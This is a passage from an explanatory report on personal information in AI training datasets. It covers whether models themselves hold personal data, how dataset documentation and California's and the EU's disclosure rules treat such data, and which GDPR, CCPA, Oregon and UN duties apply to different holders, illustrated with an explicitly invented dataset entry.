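Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Google trained a language model called VaultGemma this way in 2025, with ε of at most 2 and a tiny δ. One record could therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from the δ term. Google's tests found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The "record" in this case is a stretch of 1,024 tokens and not a person, so the guarantee is weaker for someone whose phone number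 appears on hundreds of pages.

### Is the model itself personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority gave the most permissive answer in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). It argued that a language model contains no personal data, so storing one is not processing under the GDPR. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, which lack the direct link to a person that an IP address or a vehicle identification number can have. Although models sometimes reproduce personal details, the authority didn't accept this as proof that models store them, and it thought extracting them could take disproportionate effort. It still regarded a system's inputs and outputs as potentially personal data.

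The European Data Protection Board disagreed in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted that December at the request of the Irish authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must examine each model individually. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Relevant evidence includes how the developer selected and filtered the training data and how well the model resisted attacks in testing.

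A California statute, AB 1008, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. This definition depends on what a system can output, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the weights store anything. But California's exclusion for publicly available information still applies, so a model that repeats Marta Lindqvist's email address from the chess club's page might contain no personal information under California law.

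Pythia-6.9b's status would probably differ under each approach. In Hamburg's view, the 66 items would be personal data only if they related to identifiable people, and only when they appeared in an output. The Board would find it hard to call the likelihood of extraction insignificant, because the Pile's text has circulated publicly and anyone with a copy could repeat the experiment. California's law would cover the model if any of the 66 items belonged to a California resident and fell outside the exclusion.

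The format of the data seems a poor reason to treat a model's weights as anonymous. The Hamburg paper is right that nobody can look up a person's entry in the weights and delete it, as they could in a database. But a compressed file also contains no readable names, and it is personal data if someone can easily recover them. The Board's test fits the GDPR's definition better because it depends on what people can realistically recover. Its weakness is that it sets no number for "insignificant", so a developer whose model reproduces 2.7% of known items, or 0.01%, can't tell from the opinion whether that is low enough.

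*SRB* could complicate the Board's test. A developer that kept its training data can prompt the model with the exact text that precedes an address, but a business that only rents access to the model cannot. Under the relative approach, the same model might be personal data for the developer and anonymous for the business. That approach would give neither of them much protection if ordinary questions were enough to produce the address.

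## What should a dataset's documentation say about personal information?

Most people who use a large dataset never search it, so they depend on its curators' documentation. In the simplest documentation, curators answer a yes-or-no question such as "Does the dataset contain PII?" For a dataset of Records A to F, a curator could honestly give either answer. The answer is no under the Massachusetts breach-notification list, because no record combines a name with a social security, licence or account number, but yes under the UN's definition of personal data, because Records A, D and E name people.

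Asking about "personal information" instead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the curator drops Records B and E and keeps the chess club's contact page, the unsigned post about Fabry disease, the minister's photograph and the map. California's exclusion for publicly available information probably covers the first three, and the map probably isn't personal information at all. The curator could write "contains no personal information, as California defines it" about a dataset that includes an email address, a medical condition and a captioned photo of someone's face.

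The word "contains" is ambiguous too. A released table of links might not include the children's names in Record E, even though every full download of the images does. Documentation should specify whether it describes the table, the images or both.

A statement that a dataset contains no personal information usually means only that a tool found none. A curator can't support a claim about everything in billions of records, but can report which details they searched for, how they searched, and how often the search was wrong.

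### Datasheets, dataset cards and Croissant

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, is a set of questions for curators to answer in writing. One is whether someone could identify "natural persons" from the dataset, either directly or by combining it with other data. Others are whether the dataset contains sensitive data, whether the curators notified the people concerned and obtained their consent, and whether anyone has analysed the dataset's possible impact on them.

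The questions don't cite a legal definition, although Gebru and colleagues designed some of them to bring out information about GDPR compliance. The phrase "natural persons" is European and UN vocabulary, but the question that uses it is closer to OMB's definition of PII. Gebru and colleagues also recommend a broad view of which datasets relate to people, so that any text written by a person counts. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of personal opinions in *SRB*. A curator who followed this advice would have to answer the questions about people even for a dataset of unsigned posts like Record C.

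None of the form's questions is specifically about how curators searched for personal details or how accurate the search was. Curators can mention this under preprocessing, but they can also complete the form by writing only "names may be present."

Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool's table, uses **dataset cards**, pages of text that appear with each dataset. Under the template's heading "Personal and Sensitive Information", curators are meant to state whether any data might be considered personal, sensitive or private, and to describe any anonymisation. The template gives examples, including addresses, identifiable names, religious beliefs and health data, but no definition. It also puts personal and sensitive data under one heading, though most laws separate them, so a curator who writes "no sensitive data" may have considered diagnoses but not email addresses.

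Each card also has a block of metadata that lets users filter datasets by language, size or licence. None of the standard fields covers personal information, so users can't filter for datasets whose curators checked for phone numbers, for example.

**Croissant** is a machine-readable metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. Its core vocabulary describes files, columns and licences, and a separate extension for responsible AI adds a field for personal and sensitive information. The suggested entries for that field are attributes such as gender, age, geography, language and socio-economic status, which are more useful for checking whether a dataset represents different groups than whether it exposes anyone. The email address in Record A fits none of them, and Fabry disease would have to go under "other".

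| Format | What curators describe | Definition used | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Whether someone could identify people; sensitive data; notice, consent and impact | None cited; wording close to the GDPR's | Free text |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Personal, sensitive or private data; any anonymisation | None; examples only | Free text under one heading |
| Croissant with the responsible AI extension | Sensitive attributes of people | None; suggested attributes only | Text in a machine-readable field |

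### What a user can learn from CommonPool's datasheet

CommonPool's curators used the datasheet format and accurately warned that sensitive data were "highly likely," so users knew not to assume that the dataset was clean. But the warning didn't indicate how much sensitive data to expect, and it would have applied equally to a dataset with ten résumés or with the 168,000 that the 2025 audit estimated. The curators also seem to have used "sensitive" loosely. According to Hong and colleagues, the warning included identifying information, which most privacy laws don't treat as sensitive.

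The curators reported a more useful figure for their face detector, which had a recall of 90.53% and a precision of 75.87% in their tests, compared with 93.75% and 86.09% for Amazon's commercial system. From the recall, a user can estimate that the blurring would miss about 95,000 of every million faces if the test images were typical. A similar estimate seems impossible for names or addresses in the captions, because the privacy measures that Hong and colleagues describe are face blurring and an opt-out tool, not an automatic search of the text.

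The curators also stated that CommonPool was for academic research and that they did not condone using it to train deployed models, but its licence allows commercial use. LAION-5B was CommonPool's predecessor, and its creators also advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Developers still trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of it. A statement of intended use seems to have little effect when the licence permits other uses.

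LAION-5B also shows why documentation should specify what the listed contact can do. When someone found their medical records through the dataset and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The curators didn't host the images, but they did control the table of links and captions and could have deleted the row.

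### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, any cleaning or other processing, and "whether the datasets include personal information", as the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines it. Developers must also disclose whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups.

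California's AB 2013 applies to AI systems released since January 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for models with open weights. A university that releases a chatbot to the public might therefore have to apply the CCPA's definition of personal information, even though the CCPA itself doesn't bind the university. A group that only publishes a dataset has no duty under AB 2013, because the law covers developers of AI systems.

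The CCPA definition of personal information that AB 2013 refers to excludes publicly available information. A developer who trained only on news sites and official records could therefore argue that its dataset contains no personal information, but one who trained on a general crawl would find that hard to defend. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly summarised the definition through its list of examples, and anyone reading that list would expect every developer who trains on web pages to report that its data includes personal information.

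#### What developers published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all twelve topics in fewer than 300 words. It says that "some of our data may include personal information" as California defines the term, and that the company takes steps to reduce the amount. It doesn't describe those steps or the kinds of information that remain. Users can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is different from removing it from the training data.

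Anthropic's disclosure is longer. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), it also states the datasets may contain personal information, describes this information as "incidentally" present in material from the internet, and mentions tools for obscuring sensitive data. Neither company names a specific dataset. Goodwin notes that the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary has to be.

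Anthropic uses different terms elsewhere. Its *Model training notice*, a privacy notice, refers to "personal data", and its help article on privacy requests states that some training material "will incidentally contain personal data", such as names. The California disclosure uses "may" instead of "will". This could just be a difference in drafting, but both can be correct because California's definition of personal information excludes public information.

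In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that vague disclosures fall short of the law. Anthropic states that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that it is present in their sources. Johnston calls this trivially true and says the law requires a developer to find out whether the information is there. He considers the disclosures from OpenAI and xAI similarly vague, and thinks Anthropic's may be the best of the three.

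QuillBot, a smaller company, gave a shorter and more useful answer. Its *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information?* separates the data by type. Public text, user data and synthetic data may contain personal or sensitive information, although the company automatically replaces certain sensitive fields before training. Its staff remove any personal information they find in the data they annotate. The answer doesn't give error rates or name the replaced fields, but a reader can tell which parts of the training data a person has looked at.

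#### The court challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the law takes its property, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law in March 2026. As Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports, he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win.

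The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

AB 2013 doesn't set its own penalties. Popular AI reports that enforcement would likely come through California's general unfair competition law. Until the state brings a case or issues guidance, developers have little reason to say more than that their datasets "may include" personal information.

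### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary's stated purpose is to help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. Providers must use a template that the European Commission's AI Office published on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three sections: general information, a list of data sources, and data processing. The sources include public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data.

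None of these sections is specifically about personal data. The part on user data covers data from a provider's own users, such as prompts, but the six records in this report came from a web crawl and would fall under scraped data. The processing section is about copyright reservations and the removal of illegal content. A provider could therefore complete the form without mentioning whether it had removed email addresses, and its answers would be the same under any definition of personal data.

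The template is also more helpful than AB 2013 because it requires providers to list the domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%, though smaller companies can list fewer. The image host that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool's images would almost certainly appear on such a list. Someone who had posted a résumé there could learn that the provider had scraped the site, and could then ask about their own data. Marta Lindqvist probably couldn't find out this way, because a chess club's website is too small to make the list.

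Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models since the duty to publish them began in August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "specification gap" between what data transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they require developers to disclose. Consumers can learn from a summary that a company uses personal information, which might affect which product they choose, but they can't learn whether their own posts are in the data. For that, they would need at least what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and find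 out whether the data includes it.

They also describe an "enforcement gap", which exists because outsiders can hardly check a disclosure by testing the model. A model can memorise a document without producing it, so failing to extract someone's address doesn't show that the address was absent from the training data.

### A model entry

The entry below is for an imaginary dataset of ten million records that includes Records A to F. Every figure in it is invented.

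| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the entry describes | A table of 7 million text documents and 3 million image links with captions. The images are on other websites. |
| Definition | Personal data, as in the UN's 2018 principles: information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Published information and people's professional details count. |
| Does the dataset contain it? | Yes. Examples are names on contact pages (A), captioned photographs of officials (D) and links to résumés, some with children's details (E). Some unsigned posts probably identify their writers (C). |
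| Answers under other definitions | Federal PII: yes. Massachusetts list: none found in text or captions. California: unknown, because the curators have not assessed which records are publicly available information. |
| Searched for | Names, email addresses, IP addresses, US social security numbers and North American phone numbers, in text and captions only |
| Precision, from 200 hits per type | Email addresses 94%, phone numbers 71%, IP addresses 62%, names 55%, social security numbers 0%. A hit is correct only if both the item and its type are right. |
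| What the search missed | Two curators read 1,000 random records in full and opened the images. They found personal data in 480. The tools had flagged personal data in 312 of these (65%). |
| Not searched | Text in images, faces, hidden image metadata, health details, indirect identifiers, and phone numbers from other regions |
| Countries of the people described | Among the 480 records: US 140, UK 55, India 40, Germany 15, other 30, unknown 200 |
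| Removal | Placeholders replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that the tools found. Names remain. Records C to F are unchanged. |
| Risks to groups | A few maps and lists locate minorities without naming anyone (F). The curators did not search for more. |
| Date of the search | October 2026; next review due October 2027 |
| Requests | privacy@dataset.example. The curators delete rows within 30 days and publish a new version each quarter. They can't remove images from the original websites or recall earlier copies. |

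The definition comes near the top because every later line depends on it. A broad definition suits a dataset with people from many countries. The line on other definitions lets readers in Massachusetts or California adapt the answer to their state's definition, and it stops curators from choosing a definition just so they can write "no". "Unknown" is a legitimate entry for California, and it is more informative than "may include" because it comes with the reason.

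The entry has to explain how the curators counted a correct hit, because different measures of accuracy can give very different results. In the 2023 audit, Subramani and colleagues reported both precision and "detection accuracy", which is the overlap between the text a tool flagged and any real personal information, whatever its type. Their email pattern had a precision of 74.5% but a detection accuracy of 98.3%. For social security numbers, Presidio's precision was 0% and its detection accuracy was 46.3%, apparently because many of the hits were personal information of some other kind. A datasheet that described these tools only as "98% accurate" or "46% accurate" would be literally true but wouldn't tell readers how often the tools identified the right type of information.

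Published audits lack the line on what the search missed. At one minute per record, one person can read 1,000 records in about 17 hours, which is feasible for most research groups. With 480 relevant records, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The method won't work for rare items such as credit card numbers. The curators should do the reading themselves, as Subramani and colleagues did.

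Documenting only the worst pages, such as long lists of phone numbers, would miss most of the affected documents. About 98% of the C4 documents in which Subramani and colleagues' tools found anything had six or fewer hits. Deleting the worst pages removes some of the most serious exposures but leaves nearly all of the affected documents in place, so the entry reports the share of records with personal data as well as the accuracy of the hits.

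The line on countries lists 200 of the 480 records as "unknown". The line is still useful to a company deciding whether to get advice on Indian or German law, provided the company doesn't assume that the unknown records come from countries whose laws are irrelevant.

### Does fuller disclosure do harm?

A lawyer might advise a curator not to publish documentation saying that a dataset contains children's birth dates, because the curator couldn't later claim not to have known. Some legal tests, including HIPAA's safe harbor method and California's exclusion for public information, depend partly on that kind of knowledge, so checking a dataset carefully can leave a curator in a worse legal position than not checking it at all.

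This disadvantage is real and probably explains much of the vague wording in developers' disclosures. For open datasets, though, saying nothing gives curators little protection, because anyone can run their own audit, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool. The definitions also apply whether or not the curator has documented the data. The objection is stronger for closed datasets, which outsiders can't inspect, and voluntary documentation is unlikely to overcome it. A rule that made every developer describe its search for personal information and report error rates would at least remove the advantage of not searching.

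Companies also object that disclosure helps their competitors. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire an important dataset if it learned of one it lacked. California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that the law doesn't appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

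The trade secret argument against naming sources hardly applies to personal information, whatever the courts decide about sources. A developer can report that it searched for five types of detail, with a given precision, and found personal data in 48% of a sample, without revealing where any of it came from. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) to the idea that a company can claim personal data it gathered from other people as its own trade secret.

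The risk of misuse depends on what the documentation includes. LAION-5B's creators offered a search tool so that people could find their own images and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that an adversary could use the same tool to gather information about someone else. CommonPool's published face positions have a similar problem. A datasheet for C4 that gave the address of the page containing social security numbers would be worse than no datasheet. Error rates and totals for each type of personal information carry much less risk, since they don't help anyone find a particular person.

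Curators can publish a removal list, which identifies deleted rows so that earlier users can delete them too, but anyone with an old copy can then see exactly which rows people wanted to hide. In the model entry, curators avoid this by replacing the whole dataset each quarter. Users then have to download it again, and some won't.

Membership access is safer than a search tool if the person asking has to submit a long passage, because they must already have the document. If short queries are allowed, it could work as a search tool. A "yes" to "Marta Lindqvist, Fabry disease" would reveal a diagnosis, or suggest a false one. A curator could set a minimum length for queries, or answer only people who can show that the record is about them. The writer of Record C could pass the second test only by telling the curator who they are.

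## Which legal duties follow for those who build or use a dataset?

A dataset containing personal information creates privacy duties for the organisation that holds it only if the data meet a law's definition and that law binds the organisation. For example, four organisations with identical copies of the imaginary ten-million-record dataset in the model entry would have very different duties: a US university that releases it, a large California company that trains a language model on it, a private laboratory in the EU, and an office of the UN Secretariat.

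### Which laws bind each holder?

The university has the fewest duties. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) binds only for-profit businesses, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) list government entities and many nonprofits as examples of organisations the CCPA doesn't cover. Oregon's privacy law has applied to nonprofits since July 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025), but it exempts public bodies, probably including Oregon's state universities.

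Oregon also excludes information that identifies people in connection with some kinds of research. In the text on Counsel Stack, the exclusion includes research conducted "otherwise in accordance with applicable law", which could cover almost any lawful academic dataset. Hong and colleagues expect that a nonprofit research group with data on more than 100,000 Oregonians would have to comply, but they don't discuss this exclusion.

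The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can bind organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Hong and colleagues suggest that crawling European websites could count as monitoring. That seems a stretch for a general dataset. In their 2019 guidelines on territorial scope, EU regulators don't treat all online collection as monitoring. They consider whether the organisation plans to analyse or profile people's behaviour, and the university has no such plan.

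The California company is within the CCPA if it meets any one of three thresholds, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025):

- It has annual gross revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation. The law firm Jackson Lewis gives the figure since January 2025 as $26.625 million, and notes that revenue from outside California counts.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
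- It gets at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A large company easily meets the revenue threshold. A start-up with $5 million in revenue might meet none of the thresholds, even if it scrapes data about a million Californians, because scraping isn't buying, selling or sharing.

Oregon's main threshold is also 100,000 consumers, but it counts everyone whose personal data the company controls or processes. In the model entry's sample of 1,000 records, 140 described people in the US and 200 described people whose country was unknown. If half of the unknown group are in the US, as among people whose country was known, the full dataset has about 2.4 million records about people in the US. Oregon has about 1.25% of the US population, so about 30,000 of those records would describe people in Oregon, well below the threshold. The company might still reach the threshold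 when its own customers are counted. CommonPool is more than a thousand times larger and would probably reach it alone, as Hong and colleagues argue, unless most of its records are publicly available information.

The GDPR has no size threshold. It binds the laboratory because the laboratory is established in the EU, regardless of where the people in the data live. The California company probably has to follow the GDPR too if it offers its model to Europeans.

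The UN office follows the Secretary-General's bulletin. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from legal process in national courts, so a person whose data is in the dataset can't normally sue the office under the GDPR or California law.

Suppose the writer of Record E, the résumé, lives in California and posted it on a personal website instead of an anonymous image host. The table shows what each holder would have to do.

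| Holder | Is the résumé within the definition? | Does the law bind the holder? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US university | Yes, under OMB's definition of PII | No, unless a federal grant or contract applies it | No general privacy duties |
| California company | Probably not, because the writer made it public | Yes | Probably no duties under the CCPA, except perhaps for the children's details |
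| EU laboratory | Yes | Yes | All the GDPR's duties |
| UN office | Yes | Yes, as internal policy | The bulletin's duties, with no appeal to a court for most people |

The company's legal duties depend on the definition, but the university's would stay the same if the UN's wording replaced OMB's.

### Permission and notice

The EU laboratory needs a legal basis before it collects personal data. Private developers cannot get consent from millions of strangers, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, issued in July 2026, set three conditions for this. The laboratory must have a legitimate interest, such as building a useful model, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override its own interest.

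Hong and colleagues think a dataset like CommonPool may fail the last condition, since people who posted photographs years ago could not have expected this use. The EDPB's draft is more permissive, because safeguards count in the developer's favour. It suggests precise collection criteria, filters, and leaving out websites that object to scraping or that routinely contain certain kinds of data. A laboratory that skipped health forums would not collect Record C, the unsigned post about Fabry disease.

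The laboratory also has to tell people that it holds their data, normally within a month. If contacting them individually would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, it can publish a notice instead. LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, published a notice with an email address for removal requests. Publishing a notice takes little effort, but few of the people concerned are likely to read it.

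California doesn't require a business to have a legal basis for using ordinary personal information, but the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. The business must describe the information in its privacy policy. Under the state's regulations, it doesn't have to give people a separate notice at the time of collection if it doesn't collect the information directly from them and doesn't sell or share it. A business that scrapes other people's websites only to train its own model could fit that exception.

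The UN office can choose from seven legal bases, including consent, a mandate from member states and an "overriding legitimate interest" of the organisation. The office should also provide general information about its purpose and sources, and a public notice is enough.

### Access and deletion

Under the GDPR, the writer of Record E can ask the laboratory for a copy of the data, ask for its deletion and object to its use. Californians can ask a business what personal information it has about them, but their right to delete is limited. The CCPA excludes publicly available information from this right, which covers only information that the business collected "from the consumer". A company that scraped the résumé from an image host could argue that it collected the résumé from the host. The right is therefore narrower than Hong and colleagues suggest when they write that a Californian could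 have a business delete a photo or essay it took from the web, even a public one.

Oregon's right to deletion, in section 646A.574 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, expressly covers data that a company got from other sources and data that it derived. The UN office can refuse a deletion request that is "too onerous to comply with given existing resources".

It can be very hard to find one person among billions of items. Searching text for "Marta Lindqvist" is easy, but a search for a common name might return thousands of pages about different people. No name search would find Record C, so its writer would have to point to the post. The names in Record E are inside an image. Searching photographs for a face would mean computing a faceprint for everyone in the dataset, which creates new biometric data to protect one person. Deleting one link would also not be enough when an item has been copied.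 Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 20 were duplicated across image hosts.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to answer requests, but it must reconsider if the person supplies details that make identification possible. Oregon has a similar rule in section 646A.583 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, which says a company doesn't have to connect a person to data in order to verify a request.

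California is stricter with businesses that use the data. A business can skip a search only if it keeps the information solely for legal or compliance purposes, doesn't use it commercially, and meets two other conditions. A company that trains a commercial model on the dataset therefore can't skip the search. It could refuse some requests because of "disproportionate effort", but it would have to explain why in detail, and the regulations deny this defence to businesses that never set up an adequate process for handling requests.

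### Sensitive data and children

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data about health or religion, unless an exception applies. For Record C, the laboratory could try to rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk without separating the sensitive items, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies if the set contains even one. Almost any web crawl contains at least one sensitive item. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would allow leftover sensitive data in AI training under certain conditions, but it isn't law.

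California doesn't require consent, but people can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information. This right doesn't apply if the business isn't processing the information to infer characteristics about them. This exception, which Hong and colleagues don't mention, could cover much of the training of a general language model, but not of a system for guessing people's religion from their photographs.

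Oregon requires consent for sensitive data. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes, a company has at most 15 days to stop using the data after someone revokes consent. Hong and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses scraped sensitive data without consent breaks Oregon's law by default. But the law doesn't prohibit "internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". A company relying on this exemption would have to prove that it qualifies and that its use of the data is necessary and proportionate. Experiments on an unreleased model might well qualify, but training a chatbot for sale to the public is harder to describe as internal research.

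The GDPR gives a child's interests extra weight in the balancing test, although it doesn't make children's data a special category. Its rule on parental consent applies to online services that are offered directly to children and rely on consent to process their data, so it doesn't cover the children in Record E, whose details come from a parent's résumé. Oregon treats the personal data of children under 13 as sensitive.

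California law has changed since Hong and colleagues wrote that it doesn't treat children's information as sensitive. Under the regulations in force since January 2026, personal information is sensitive if the business actually knows that the person is under 16. One example in the regulations is a toy seller that collects children's names, addresses and birthdays. A company that has never opened Record E could deny knowing that it describes children, but that would be harder if the company's own software had extracted the birth dates.

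### Assessments, security and breaches

The EU laboratory would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, since it processes sensitive data on a large scale. The UN office needs one too. Oregon requires an assessment for any processing of sensitive data, and the maximum penalty under its law is $7,500 per violation, according to JD Supra's article *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

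California now requires businesses to assess risks when they process sensitive information, with some exceptions for employers, or use personal information to train certain systems, including facial recognition. Training a language model isn't on the list, but a crawl that contains sensitive information could still require an assessment. If the processing began before 2026 and continues, the business has until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. It can't describe its purpose as "to improve our services", so "to train AI" may be too vague as well. Larger businesses will also need a yearly cybersecurity audit. According to Mondaq's *Understanding CCPA Cybersecurity Audits*, the first is due by 1 April 2028 for those with revenue above $100 million.

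If hackers steal the data, the laboratory normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The UN office notifies people "when appropriate". In the US, the states have separate breach laws, which cover fewer kinds of information than the privacy acts but often more organisations. California's breach law has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a private university that does business there. Since January 2026, it has required organisations to notify people within 30 days.

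The breach laws also exclude less of the information that is public than the privacy acts do. Oregon's breach law, Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS) 646A.602, excludes lawfully public government records but not everything people post about themselves. A résumé posted online with a driver's licence number could therefore be exempt from a state's privacy act but covered by its breach law. This matters mainly for private copies, since downloading a dataset from a public page doesn't breach its confidentiality.

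After a breach of scraped data, a company that has no way to contact the people in it may be able to notify them publicly. California accepts notices on a website and in the media when an organisation lacks contact details, and the GDPR allows a public announcement when individual notices would take disproportionate effort. These rules are less strict than Hong and colleagues suggest when they warn that such a company couldn't comply.

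### One standard for everyone, or tags by jurisdiction?

A holder subject to several laws could treat all data that meets the broadest of their definitions as protected, wherever the person lives. It would then never have to find out where anyone lives, and a new state law would be less likely to force it to rebuild the dataset.

The burden of a broad definition depends on what a company does with the protected records. In the model entry's sample, 48% of records contained personal data, so deleting them all would remove about half of the dataset, including news reports and photographs of ministers. A broad definition is practical only if it leads to lighter measures, such as filters, an impact assessment and a process for requests. A company can also adopt the broadest definition without adopting every law's strictest duty. If it followed Oregon's consent rule worldwide, it could keep hardly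 any sensitive data.

The alternative is to tag each record with the jurisdiction of the person it describes and apply only that jurisdiction's rules. This keeps more data and avoids extending rights to people whose laws don't provide them. In the model entry's sample, however, the country was unknown for 42% of the records with personal data. Tags are often guesses, since a web address ending in ".de" is weak evidence of where a forum user lives, and people move. Guessing someone's location from their writing also adds new personal information to the dataset.

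Tagging doesn't help the EU laboratory much, because the GDPR protects everyone in its data. It is more useful to the California company. Wrongly tagging a Texan as a Californian only creates some unnecessary work, but if the company wrongly tags a Californian as living in a place with no privacy law, it may break the CCPA. The company should therefore give records with no reliable tag the broad treatment, which reduces the amount of work that tagging saves.

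Tagging the source is probably more worthwhile than tagging the person. A crawler already records whether a page came from a newspaper, a government site, a forum or an image host, and California's and Oregon's exclusions depend partly on the source. The company would also have to keep the excluded records apart from its customer data. In its *Privacy Law FAQs for Nonprofits*, the Oregon Department of Justice explains that combining public property records with an organisation's own data about a donor makes the whole "bundle" personal data.

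### What have regulators and courts decided?

Clearview AI has received the clearest penalties for scraping. The US company collected billions of photographs from the web and built a face search engine for police. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The regulators held that photographs remain protected after they are put online. In the UK, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement, but a higher tribunal decided in October 2025 that UK data protection law covered its processing.

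In the US, Clearview settled a class action in 2025 by giving the people in its database a claim to 23% of the company's value. The claims were based largely on an Illinois biometric data law, which has no general exclusion for photographs people have posted publicly. These cases are a weaker guide for the university or the laboratory, because Clearview's whole purpose was to identify people.

In November 2024, the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court considered only jurisdiction. OpenAI had gained a recognised establishment in Ireland in February 2024, while the case was pending, so the Italian regulator should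 have passed the case to its Irish counterpart. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* confirms that the court's full reasons, available since 28 May, don't address whether OpenAI complied with the GDPR.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, Germany, considered whether AI training was lawful and refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and gave weight to its safeguards, including users' ability to object or make their posts private. It also held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data would apply to other people mentioned in the posts only once they asked for removal. This second holding is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on bulk collection.

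The Cologne ruling came in urgent proceedings, without a full trial. It also helps scrapers less than it helps Meta, which could notify its own users through their accounts and give them an objection form. The people in the EU laboratory's dataset have no accounts with it, so it can't easily offer them a choice before training begins.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian fine as the only final GDPR decision about the launch of generative AI, and argues that regulators have achieved more through negotiation. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its training plans for nearly a year. In 2024 it took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop.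 Such agreements change what one company does, but other developers can't learn from them which legal arguments would succeed.

The unresolved questions from the OpenAI case are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which also supervises many of the largest developers. On 4 December, the Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks talking with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.
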